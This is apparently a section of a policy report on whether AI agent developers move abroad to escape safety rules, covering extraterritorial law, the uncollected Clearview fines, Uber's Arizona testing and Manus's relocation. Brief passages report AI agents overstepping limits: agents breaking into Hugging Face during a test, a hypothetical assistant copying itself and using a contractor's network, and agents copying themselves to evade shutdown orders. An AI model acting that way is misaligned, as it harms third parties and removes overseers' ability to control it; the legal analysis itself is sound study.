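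The comparison with finance is limited because hidden money is useful to its owner even if it sits unused, while an agent has to contact websites, sellers or voters, and each contact can leave evidence. Secrecy also drives away customers who want to know whom they are buying from. Nussbaum's argument therefore applies best to agents built for fraud or manipulation, whose owners were unlikely to follow the rules anyway.

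### Experiments on people abroad

Arun (2024), a legal scholar at Yale, is more concerned with well-known companies. In *Transnational AI and Corporate Imperialism*, Arun argues that competition pushes them to label data in one country, experiment in another and pilot potentially harmful products in a third. Microsoft reportedly tried its Bing chatbot in India first. Indian users' complaints about disturbing conversations apparently had no effect until a New York Times journalist wrote about the problem.

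*AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives other examples of such experiments. Organisations have tested biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and mobile phone companies have offered their African customers to firms seeking testers for new financial apps.

Arun compares harmful AI products to pesticides that companies cannot sell in the United States but still export. Some of the harm returns, because Americans eat imported food grown with those pesticides. An agent could do damage at home much faster, because it can reach computers anywhere from the country where its developer is testing it.

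Strictly speaking, these experiments are not regulatory arbitrage, because the company changes who is exposed. Indian users were exposed to the risk before American users. This makes Arun's argument harder to answer, because a European law that covers every sale to a European does not protect people in a country where the company is only experimenting. In *The Silicon Valley Effect*, Arun (2025) adds that the industry influences the laws and treaties meant to restrain it.

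### What a move could be worth

An invented example shows how large the incentive might be. An agent earns its developer $10 million a year and has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $200 million of harm, so the expected harm is $4 million a year. In its home country, the developer spends $2 million on compliance and pays for all the harm. That leaves an expected profit of $4 million.

The developer could instead run the agent through a company in a permissive country, where compliance costs $0.2 million. The company has $1 million of capital and its owners can lose no more than that, so accidents cost them an average of $20,000 a year. The expected profit rises to $9.78 million, minus the value of any market the developer loses by moving. Some customers may refuse to buy from abroad, or their governments may block the agent.

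The developer gains by moving if the market it loses is worth less than $5.78 million a year. It could give up more than half its revenue and still gain. If it lost no customers, it could pay the host country $1 million a year and keep most of the benefit.

Cheaper compliance accounts for $1.8 million of the gain. The other $3.98 million comes from leaving victims uncompensated, so the result depends heavily on who can collect damages and where. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time and does not include any lost market.

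| Assumption | Expected profit at home | Expected profit abroad | Gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $4.00 million | $9.78 million | $5.78 million |
| The developer has only $1 million to lose at home too | $7.98 million | $9.78 million | $1.80 million |
| Victims can collect their full losses after the move | $4.00 million | $5.80 million | $1.80 million |
| The home country's compliance rules still apply after the move | $4.00 million | $7.98 million | $3.98 million |
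| The home rules still apply and victims can collect in full | $4.00 million | $4.00 million | $0 |
| The possible harm is $2 million instead of $200 million | $7.96 million | $9.78 million | $1.82 million |

The second row is the hardest to reconcile with the view that developers will leave. Companies can have limited liability in all five legal systems, so a developer may be able to avoid most of the damages without moving. It gains much more from moving if its home country makes it hold capital or insurance, or lets courts take the owner's other money to pay damages.

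The example also assumes that the risk stays at 2 percent without the $2 million of compliance. If the risk instead doubled to 4 percent, the developer's profit abroad would fall by only $20,000, but the losses that victims bear would rise from about $4 million to about $8 million a year.

The calculation also overstates the case for moving because it leaves out what a $200 million accident would do to the rest of the developer's business. A company worth billions would risk losing customers, investors and staff for less than $6 million a year in extra profit, though a small company with one product would have much less to lose.

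### Which agents could move

Real developers face this incentive only if a country is willing to host them, the activity can move there, and victims cannot reach the developers' assets.

El Salvador is a good example of a willing host. According to García & Bodán's *El Salvador will promote Artificial Intelligence with a new law*, registered developers are exempt from liability for misuse of their tools by third parties and for use outside the country. The exemption comes from the Legislative Assembly of El Salvador's *Decreto N.° 234* (2025), which lawmakers amended later that year. The exemption for use abroad fits the strategic model closely, because El Salvador gets the business while foreigners bear the harm. However, foreign courts may not recognize it.

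Richer countries can be permissive too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that Japan, Singapore and India do not require developers to evaluate their models. In that survey, countries with stronger AI industries tended to choose voluntary rules, while some with weaker industries were drafting the strictest duties, though none of those drafts had become law. This is the opposite of the usual view that poor countries lower their standards to attract business.

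The best reason to doubt that countries will stay willing to host agent companies is that they may gain little from it. Ireland gained well-paid jobs as a host, but a company with an electronic address and no staff, which Argentina's government wants to allow, would bring almost none. A tax high enough to make up for that would reduce the company's gain from moving.

A host country can also turn against a company. Worldcoin, a digital identity and cryptocurrency project, gave Kenyans tokens in return for their biometric data. It registered more than 350,000 people within a week of its launch there, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*. *Regulatory entrepreneurship’s threat to digital sovereignty* (2026) says the company complied only minimally with data protection rules. Kenya's High Court declared the collection unlawful in May 2025, and Techweez (2026) reports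 that the data regulator confirmed the data's final deletion the following January. Worldcoin did not use AI agents, but a developer that moved to a country for its weak rules would run a similar risk.

El Salvador has also begun to add rules. PwC's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnología* reports that in August 2025 the country's new AI agency issued an operating framework that covers companies established there. A year later the agency was operating but still had no website, according to Morrison Foerster.

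Some developers may prefer predictable rules to weak ones. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, describes Austria's hope of attracting top AI labs to the EU, where legal stability looks more valuable after American politics disrupted companies such as Anthropic. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found few agents in offshore centres. Of the 30 agents it examined, 13 came from companies incorporated in Delaware, 5 from companies incorporated in China, and 4 from other countries, including Manus from the Cayman Islands. But because the index covers well-known products, it would miss agents whose owners are hiding.

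Digital business has moved between countries before. In July 2017 the US securities regulator announced that some sales of cryptocurrency tokens fell under securities law. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) compares token sales by region from 2014 to 2021. After the announcement, the number of sales per month rose by about 14 more in Europe than it did on average in other regions.

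That figure makes the shift look larger than it was, because Europe was already ahead and the whole market was booming. Europe's share of sales rose from 43 percent to 50 percent by the paper's counts. Sharma and colleagues still find a shift when they measure proportional growth, but they do not claim that the American announcement caused it. They also located most sellers by where the company was registered, so some of the shift may have been only in where companies registered, not where they operated.

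Agents that need little more than an internet connection, such as those that trade cryptocurrency or send mass messages, could move to a permissive country about as easily as a token sale. Warehouse robots can't move this way because they have to be where the goods are. The view is most doubtful for the most capable agents, because training their models takes enormous data centres and scarce specialists, which few small permissive countries have. However, a developer could train a model in one country and run copies in another.

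Developers might find it easier to move tests abroad than sales, because a test has no customers and moving it loses no market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a developer testing similar agents on rented servers in a permissive country could cause the same damage.

Victims' access to its assets is the hardest condition for a large developer to escape. Large developers usually have offices, staff and bank accounts in the countries where they sell. Even if they sell through a foreign subsidiary, customers owe that subsidiary money that a court may be able to seize. The deployer is also often in the victim's country. If a European shop uses a foreign agent that injures someone, the victim can sue the shop, so the shop has a reason to avoid suppliers that won't share the cost.

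An anonymous owner who takes payment in cryptocurrency and uses an agent to defraud strangers is much harder to reach. But anonymity protects that owner more than any country's lenient AI law does.

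## The view that national laws reach across borders

Most developers of AI agents want to sell openly to paying customers, who live in countries with courts and regulators. A developer that moves to a permissive country but keeps selling to Europeans or Koreans may therefore face much the same legal obligations as before. If its customers' laws still bind it and their courts can collect what it owes, it gains nothing from the move that looked profitable in the invented example.

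A law has extraterritorial scope if it is written to apply to people outside the country that made it. National laws are strongest on scope, but scope alone doesn't make a foreign company pay. A court or regulator must also have power over the company, and somebody must be able to collect the money, which is where national laws are weakest.

### Laws that follow the customer

Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers any provider that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A developer in Buenos Aires that sells a shopping agent in Lyon has the same duties as one in Paris.

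The Act also covers foreign developers and deployers if the system's output is used in the EU. Without that rule, a recruitment firm in Texas could avoid the Act by running a hiring agent on its own servers, never offering it in Europe, and emailing the rankings to a German employer.

It isn't clear how far the output rule goes. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that the Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article says only "used". Suppose the Texas firm ranks applicants for an American client, which forwards the list to its Munich office without telling the firm. The article's wording would cover the firm, but the preamble's would not. A preamble can guide judges but cannot override the article, so foreign firms would be unwise to rely on it.

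Article 2 also leaves out testing before release, except tests in real-world conditions, so it may not cover a closed test like OpenAI's.

### Somebody with a local address

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, as the lawyer Yi Su-gyeong explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (2026). A foreign AI company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of four conditions:

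- revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year
- at least 10 billion won of that year's revenue from AI services
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over three months
- an earlier fine for disobeying the ministry's order to stop or correct a violation.

The representative submits safety results for the most advanced models, asks the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact, and checks that the documents on high-impact systems are accurate and current. If it breaks the law while doing this work, the company that appointed it is responsible.

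In August 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that only Anthropic had registered a representative and that the ministry was urging other companies to do so. The fine for not appointing one is a flat 20 million won, about $13,000, even for repeat offenses. IAPP criticizes the thresholds for exempting all but the largest foreign firms. That seems a little harsh, since $6.6 million in AI revenue doesn't make a company one of the largest. But a risky new company with few users and little revenue doesn't need a representative.

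A separate consumer law may do more for the customer with forty batteries. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, reports that South Korea's Fair Trade Commission will require large overseas platforms to name representatives by 21 January 2027. The representatives will handle consumer disputes as well as official inquiries.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires foreign developers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint a representative. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must stop representing the developer and alert the authorities. A developer that supplies only a shopping agent built on someone else's model would generally not need a representative.

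Under the Product Liability Directive, people injured by a foreign manufacturer's product can sue its importer or EU representative. If there is neither, a warehouse company that stores and ships the product can be liable. If the victim can't identify any of these, they can ask the distributor to name one, and a distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable. The same rule can apply to an online platform that makes a product look like its own.

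Legislators designed this chain for physical goods shipped from abroad. An agent that a customer downloads from a website in Argentina may have no importer, and it passes through no warehouse. Unless an app store or another distributor supplied the agent, the visitor with burned hands may be able to sue only the foreign developer for the faulty software.

### Whose law applies, and in whose court

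A developer usually can't escape liability for an injury by relying on the law of its own country. Under Article 4 of Rome II, a 2007 EU regulation, courts in every member state except Denmark generally decide claims for harm outside a contract under the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the careless act took place. If both sides live in the same country, its law applies instead. Courts can also depart from the general rule if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country.

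Article 5 has a special sequence for defective products:

1. The law of the country where the victim lives applies if the product was on sale there.
2. Otherwise, the law of the country where someone acquired the product applies, if it was on sale there.
3. Otherwise, the law of the country where the damage occurred applies, again if the product was on sale there.

If the company could not reasonably have foreseen that its product, or one like it, would be on sale in that country, the law of the company's own country applies.

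Suppose the visitor lives in Poland and burns her hands in a kitchen in Spain, and the agent's developer is in El Salvador. If the developer sells the agent in Poland, a Spanish court would normally apply Polish law. If it sells the agent only in Spain, the court would apply Spanish law. El Salvador's exemption for harm abroad would be irrelevant in either case.

Developers often choose the law of their home state in their terms of service. But if a developer directs its business at a consumer's country, the EU's Rome I regulation preserves the protections in the consumer's own law that a contract cannot waive. EU rules also let the consumer sue in their home country.

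Chinese and Japanese courts also begin with the law on the victim's side of the transaction. For defective products, China's main rule applies the law of the victim's habitual residence, and Japan's applies the law of the place where the victim received the product.

American courts must first decide whether they may hear the case. Under the Constitution, a state's courts can generally judge an outside company only if it deliberately dealt with that state and the claim relates to those dealings. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey lost four fingers in an English company's metal-cutting machine. The Supreme Court threw out the case because the company had sold to the United States in general, through a distributor, without targeting New Jersey specifically.

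In later cases, courts have been more willing to let victims sue where they live. In 2021 the Supreme Court let people in Montana and Minnesota sue Ford in their home states over cars it had first sold elsewhere, because Ford advertised and serviced the same models in both states. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let a Californian sue a Canadian payments company that had allegedly put tracking software on his phone knowing he was in California. It did not matter that the company treated shoppers everywhere the same way.

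A developer that sells subscriptions to Californians should therefore expect to defend itself in California. The outcome is less clear when an agent acts in a place where its developer never meant to do business. If an agent working for a customer in Chile breaks into a hospital's computers in Ohio, the developer can argue that nobody targeted Ohio. Classing the agent as a tool may even help the developer, because a tool cannot choose which state to deal with.

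### The Brussels effect

A developer that has to obey EU law for its European customers might find it cheaper to follow that law everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect in 2012. It depends on strict rules, a market too large to give up, and a product that is expensive to make in two versions.

In 2022, the researchers Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of the AI Act to spread in this way, especially among large American companies with high-risk systems. In 2025, Lancieri and colleagues thought this was unlikely in the short to medium term. Meta and Apple had delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

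National laws probably reach across borders more through their effect on models than through their effect on agents. Training a leading model is so expensive that a developer would rather not do it twice, so if the EU's code leads the developer to fix a dangerous tendency in the model, people outside the EU benefit too. An agent's behaviour toward strangers is much cheaper to vary. A developer can make its agent disclose that it is AI when it deals with Europeans and turn the disclosure off for everyone else.

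The case for national laws doesn't depend on the Brussels effect, though. European law can protect Europeans even if every developer ignores it elsewhere.

### A hundred million euros that nobody collected

Clearview AI is the best evidence that a law can cover a foreign company and still fail to control it. The company sells facial recognition, not agents. It collects photos of faces from the internet, and noyb, an Austrian digital rights group, reports that Clearview claims to have more than 60 billion. Police forces and other clients upload a photo of a face and receive matching photos with links to where they appeared.

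The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, covers foreign companies whose data processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU. Regulators in several countries found that Clearview had broken it, and the UK regulator made a similar finding.

| Country | Fine | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) | Still unpaid in April 2025; the regulator sought American help to notify the company |
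| Greece | €20 million (2022) | Consular staff in New York couldn't deliver the decision |
| France | €20 million (2022) and €5.2 million (2023) | Clearview had skipped its hearing and then failed to comply |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024), plus up to €5.1 million for continued violations | Clearview didn't object, so it can't appeal |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million (2022) | Clearview appealed; the case continues |

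The EU fines add up to €95.7 million, or about €100 million with the extra Dutch penalties. *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italy's IrpiMedia, found in April 2025 that Clearview had paid none of the fines. In October 2025 noyb reported that the company was still ignoring the European authorities, and no payment has been reported since.

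The Greek case shows how a fine can go uncollected. The regulator sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, where Clearview has its legal address. According to an internal consular document from September 2024, no representative had come to receive it. Greece's tax authority would normally collect the fine, but Clearview has no business in Greece for the authority to act against. A Greek official told Solomon, "We don't expect to get the payment."

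Clearview was required to appoint a representative in the EU for regulators to contact but never did, which the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists as a further violation. Such a duty works on companies that already intend to comply.

Clearview AI says the GDPR doesn't apply to it. Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024) reports that its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said it had no place of business and no customers in the Netherlands or the EU. In Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*, he calls the Dutch decision "unenforceable", and so far it has not been enforced.

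### Winning on scope and losing on collection

British courts have examined Clearview's argument about scope more closely than anyone else. In 2023 a tribunal held that the UK's Information Commissioner had no power to fine Clearview, because the company served foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

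The judges gave "behavioural monitoring" a broad meaning, which can include software that collects, sorts and stores data for later use, even if no human is watching. The law also covers a foreign company whose processing relates to monitoring by its clients. Clifford Chance's *The reach of GDPR and the breadth of behavioural monitoring* (2025) explains that the respect courts owe to foreign states does not generally give immunity to a private company that sells services to those states. An agent that scrapes the web for information about people in Britain could meet the same test, wherever its developer is.

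The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). No judgment had been reported by early December. Clearview denies monitoring anyone's behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If Clearview loses, the case returns to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified, and even if the fine is upheld, the regulator would still have to collect it.

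Clearview does pay when someone can reach its assets. French and Greek regulators could not collect anything from the company, but in June 2024 it agreed to settle a privacy lawsuit in Illinois. Lawyers estimated that the deal could be worth more than $50 million. Clearview didn't have enough cash, so most of that value was a stake in the company for Illinois residents.

Google, by contrast, has large European offices and sells to millions of Europeans, so it can't ignore European fines, though it can contest them in court. In July 2026 the EU's top court upheld a €4.1 billion antitrust fine on the company, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*. *Ireland’s data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Irish privacy regulator also gave Google six months to change its practices.

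Europe's rules have still done Clearview some harm. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face heavy penalties for using Clearview's service, and Sweden fined its police about €250,000 in 2021 for using it. CPO Magazine argues that even unpaid fines deter similar firms and make it harder for Clearview to set up in the EU.

But Clearview can expose Europeans to its product without having European customers. The claim that a developer must obey the law where its customers live is true, though it leaves out people who are not customers.

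The Dutch authority has investigated whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria, where some privacy violations are crimes. If prosecutors take up the case, Clearview's executives could face jail, particularly if they travel to Europe.

### Why damages travel better than fines

A 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warned that GDPR fines might be unenforceable abroad. Courts in many countries, including the United States, won't collect a foreign government's penalties without a treaty.

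Under the laws of most American states, courts generally enforce a foreign judgment for private damages, though not for fines or taxes, as long as the foreign court had jurisdiction and its procedure was fair. If the visitor won damages in Spain against a developer in Delaware, she could ask a Delaware court to enforce the judgment against the developer's bank account. She would need an American lawyer, and the developer would probably argue that the Spanish court lacked jurisdiction.

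Enforcement is less predictable elsewhere. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 requires its members to enforce many of one another's civil judgments. The EU and the United Kingdom have joined it, but the United States has signed but not ratified it, and China and Japan have not joined. A victim who wins in one of the five legal systems may therefore have to relitigate all or nearly all of the case in another.

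### Resistance from Washington

The American government has made foreign regulators' work harder. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that burden American companies. That August the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned large tech companies that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to satisfy foreign governments might break American law. In December 2025 the State Department imposed entry bans on four campaigners and Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's online content law.

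In practice, European regulators sometimes need help from American officials. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that in 2025 Italy was working with the Federal Trade Commission just to notify Clearview of its fine.

Pressure from Washington has not stopped Europe from fining companies that have a presence there, including Google in September 2026. It may have made officials more cautious, but that is hard to measure. The pressure also gives little support to the view that developers will move to small permissive countries. The United States can threaten the EU with tariffs because Europeans want to sell to Americans. A developer that moved from California to El Salvador would lose that protection, because El Salvador has no such leverage.

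### An AI-run company with no money

Suppose a Spanish court orders an Argentine automated company to pay for the burned hands, and the company has $500. Rome II does not determine whether its owner must pay the rest, because it excludes members' personal liability for a company's debts. Company law determines whether anyone else is liable, even if the law of the victim's country determines what the company owes.

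American courts usually apply the company law of the place of incorporation. If Argentina passed the government's bill, they would normally start from its narrow exception to limited liability for owners who had misused the company. A court could refuse to apply foreign law that offended its own state's basic policies, but that argument would be hard to win because limited liability is so common.

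German courts have been less accommodating. For many companies from outside the EU, they look at where people actually run the business. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company run from Germany as a kind of partnership, whose members are personally liable for its debts. Treaties protect some foreign companies, including American ones, from this treatment. Someone in Munich who ran agents through a shell company abroad could therefore lose limited liability. If software made all the decisions, judges would first have to work out where the company's management was, which could be the owner's home, the data centre, or nowhere in particular.

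Limited liability also doesn't protect owners from claims over their own negligence. The visitor could argue that the owner was negligent in giving an untested agent control of a charger. The law of the place of harm would normally govern that claim, so an owner with a house in Madrid would have reason to worry. Courts don't seem to have dealt with a company run entirely by AI yet, but they have many ways to hold an owner responsible if they can identify one.

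### Agents that nobody claims

All these rules depend on there being someone to sue. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical case in which a person's AI assistant offers to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies, including some small open-source ones. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

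The article compares identifying the human behind an AI's acts to banks' duty to know their customers. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it. It proposes that organisations admit only registered agents. A bank could do this fairly easily, but an agent that breaks into a computer bypasses the admission check.

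Regulators also lose a point of control with open models, because developers can't switch off downloaded copies, and fining developers won't change what those copies do. The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or come under its bans or transparency rules. It also exempts people who use AI privately from deployers' duties. Using a downloaded agent for fraud is still a crime, but the police have to find the user to enforce the law.

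An agent might have no owner, for example if its owner died while the agent was still paying for a server in cryptocurrency. American courts have some experience with defendants that nobody can locate. In 2022 the US commodities regulator sued Ooki DAO, the successor to the bZx lending service, and a judge let the regulator deliver the lawsuit through the help chat box on the DAO's website. Nobody came to court to defend the case. In June 2023 the court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the DAO to shut down its website.

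An order like that works best if a hosting company or domain registry can carry it out. It would be less useful against an agent that could move to another machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites October 2026 research from Anthropic suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

### Which developers are within reach

Large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have customers and assets in many countries, so they would face much the same claims even if they moved their headquarters to El Salvador. A government may also have power over a company because of the company's people and history. China, for example, blocked the foreign purchase of Manus even though Manus was incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

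A developer that has customers in a country but no assets there is harder to control. The authorities can press app stores, payment companies and business customers to drop it, which is a serious threat if its sales in that country matter. Victims may also be able to enforce a damages award where the developer keeps its money, but regulators will have more trouble collecting a fine.

Developers with no customers or assets in the victim's country are mostly out of reach unless their own government helps. Clearview stayed out of reach from New York, so a developer doesn't need an offshore address. PimEyes, another facial recognition service, seems closer to the offshore case. Solomon reports that it is believed to be registered in Belize, and that similar services operate anonymously and take payment in cryptocurrency. PimEyes denies that it processes biometric data.

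National laws that reach across borders give developers of commercial agents much less reason to move abroad. These laws have much less effect on agents that steal, spy or attack computers, because their owners can profit from people in a country without selling anything there.

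## What developers have done so far

There is no well-documented case of a developer moving an AI agent to another country to escape safety rules. The nearest cases are a car company that moved its tests within the United States, an agent company that changed countries for other reasons, and large firms that kept products out of Europe. Shipping and manufacturing have much longer records of companies moving to escape rules.

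### Uber takes its cars to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving Volvos on San Francisco streets without the testing permit that California required. The permit cost $150, according to The Daily Beast. Uber argued that its cars were not autonomous under the state's definition, because a person sat in each one ready to take over. KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?* reports that one of the cars drove through a red light during the dispute, and that the state attorney general's office threatened to sue.

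California's Department of Motor Vehicles then revoked the registrations of 16 Uber self-driving cars. Uber sent its cars to Arizona by truck on 22 December, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016).

In its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), the Arizona Department of Transportation advertised that the state required "no special permits or licensing". Governor Doug Ducey promised "open arms and wide open roads" and accused California of holding back innovation with bureaucracy, according to Automotive Fleet.

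Uber's motive for moving to Arizona is uncertain, though the timing suggests it wanted to escape California's stricter rules. Uber had already been testing cars in the Phoenix area since August 2016, and Fortune (2016) reported that a spokesman declined to say whether the dispute had caused the move. Uber also had a commercial reason to prefer Arizona, because California's test permits bar developers from charging passengers. By March 2017, Uber was carrying paying passengers in a Phoenix suburb.

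Uber probably objected to the California permit mainly because of the duties that came with it, such as reporting every crash and publishing how often the automated system had to hand over control. The $150 fee can't have mattered to the company. But Uber gave in within three months, and in March 2017 it became the 26th company with a California permit, while its tests in Arizona continued.

### The crash in Tempe

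On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the car's path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it was too late to avoid one by braking. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in that situation and to rely on the human operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. The operator was looking down towards her phone, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

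A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more test cars on the road.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

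That last finding is the best official evidence that weak rules on testing AI contributed to a death. It does not show that the woman would have lived if Uber had followed California's rules from the start. California required trained operators and testing in controlled conditions before road tests, but Uber already trained its operators for three weeks. California also allowed a single operator, and its rules, as the NTSB describes them, did not clearly require Uber to leave Volvo's automatic braking on.

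Pennsylvania officials came closer to addressing the problem in guidance they wrote partly in response to the crash. For tests above 25 miles per hour, they ask for either a second operator or extra training for a lone operator. The NTSB says no comprehensive study has checked whether any state's rules make tests safer.

Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's tests. But when the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, Arizona still hadn't changed its requirements, and other developers could test there just as Uber had. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

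Uber's move was not regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense, and neither were the experiments abroad that Arun describes. Uber's move shifted the risk from pedestrians in San Francisco to pedestrians in Tempe. A law that applies based on where the customer is would not have protected the woman who died.

### Most car developers stayed in California

California had stricter rules than Arizona for testing self-driving cars, yet the number of companies with a California test permit grew from 26 in March 2017 to 62 in January 2019. The companies presumably wanted access to California's engineers, investors and future customers, and considered the permit a small burden by comparison.

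All six companies testing self-driving cars in Pennsylvania asked for oversight that they could have avoided. The state could not make them apply for a permit, but they applied because a permit served as a stamp of approval. One of them, Uber, resumed its tests in Pittsburgh in December 2018 with two operators in each car and a top speed of 25 miles per hour.

Companies were much less willing to file reports that brought them no benefit. Only 16 had sent the federal government a voluntary safety report by the time of the NTSB's investigation, and the government did not assess those reports.

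One weakness of the permit figures is that a company can hold a permit in California and do its riskiest driving elsewhere, as Uber did. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened its first fully driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Arizona's light rules may have helped it launch there first, though wide roads and dry weather also helped. Waymo later brought its driverless service to California, where the NTSB is investigating a 2026 crash in Santa Monica that slightly injured a student.

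### Manus moves to Singapore

One agent company, Manus, has changed countries. It launched its agent from China in March 2025, and Chinese state media praised it. In April, the Californian venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at nearly $500 million.

By that summer Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes a new structure with a holding company in the Cayman Islands and an operating company in Singapore. About 40 of the 120 employees, the core engineers, moved, and the others lost their jobs. In December 2025 Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion (Caixin, *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal*, 2026).

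Manus most likely moved for access to American investment. Since January 2025, US rules have restricted American investment in some Chinese AI companies, and the Treasury Department had begun asking about Benchmark's stake in Manus. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) reports that Manus moved almost immediately afterwards.

According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, a company founded in China that wants to look non-Chinese to American officials must now put its headquarters abroad, refuse state funds, and keep its data and most of its earnings and spending outside China. Manus went further and blocked visitors with Chinese internet addresses. The company also wanted to keep using American models such as Claude.

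Some observers suspected that Manus was trying to get advanced Nvidia chips, which the United States does not let companies sell freely to China. Manus denied this, according to Malay Mail (2025), and pointed out that it doesn't train large language models.

KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* gives a different explanation, citing reports that Manus mainly wanted to reduce its exposure to tightening regulation in China. If those were safety rules, Manus would be the example that the first view lacks.

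Manus is unlikely to have moved to escape Chinese rules on AI agents. China published its policy document on agents in May 2026, almost a year after the move. Its binding rules on generative AI were already in force in 2025, but they covered only services for the Chinese public, so Manus could have avoided them by selling only abroad. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a Beijing lawyer lists export controls, limits on moving data and restrictions on investment as the rules that Chinese startups hope to loosen by setting up offshore. None of these rules concerns harm caused by agents.

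Manus therefore moved for capital and market access. The move partly resembles regulatory arbitrage, but of American investment law rather than AI law. The founders, core engineers and product stayed the same, and the new address made it easier for an American fund to invest.

### China undoes the sale

On 27 April 2026 China's state planning commission ordered the parties to undo the sale. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) calls it the first time China had reversed a completed deal under its security review of foreign investment. The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than any particular company. O'Melveny takes this as a sign that officials were focused on the Chinese business behind the Singapore registration.

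China's legal basis for blocking the deal was debatable. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* points out that the review covers investments inside Chinese territory, while Meta had bought a company in Singapore. It was also unclear how China could force two foreign companies to comply.

China had other ways to apply pressure. The authorities had reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, and Semafor notes that Meta earns billions of dollars a year from advertisers in China. Meta did not contest the order.

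Separating the two companies took months. Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems at the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Later that month, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Tencent and other early investors planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion. Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

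As it separated from Meta in August, Manus gave customers 12 days to save their work before it deleted some of the data they had created since 29 December 2025, according to Stanciuc's *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that Manus was independent again under its original founders by early September.

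The episode supports the view that a government can keep control over a company that has left, but only under certain conditions. China could act because it had power over the founders and Meta had something to lose there. China also cared a great deal about who owned the technology, and a government might not make the same effort to protect foreigners from a dangerous agent. According to Semafor, Manus had reportedly obtained Beijing's approval for the original move, so China's objection was to the sale to an American company.

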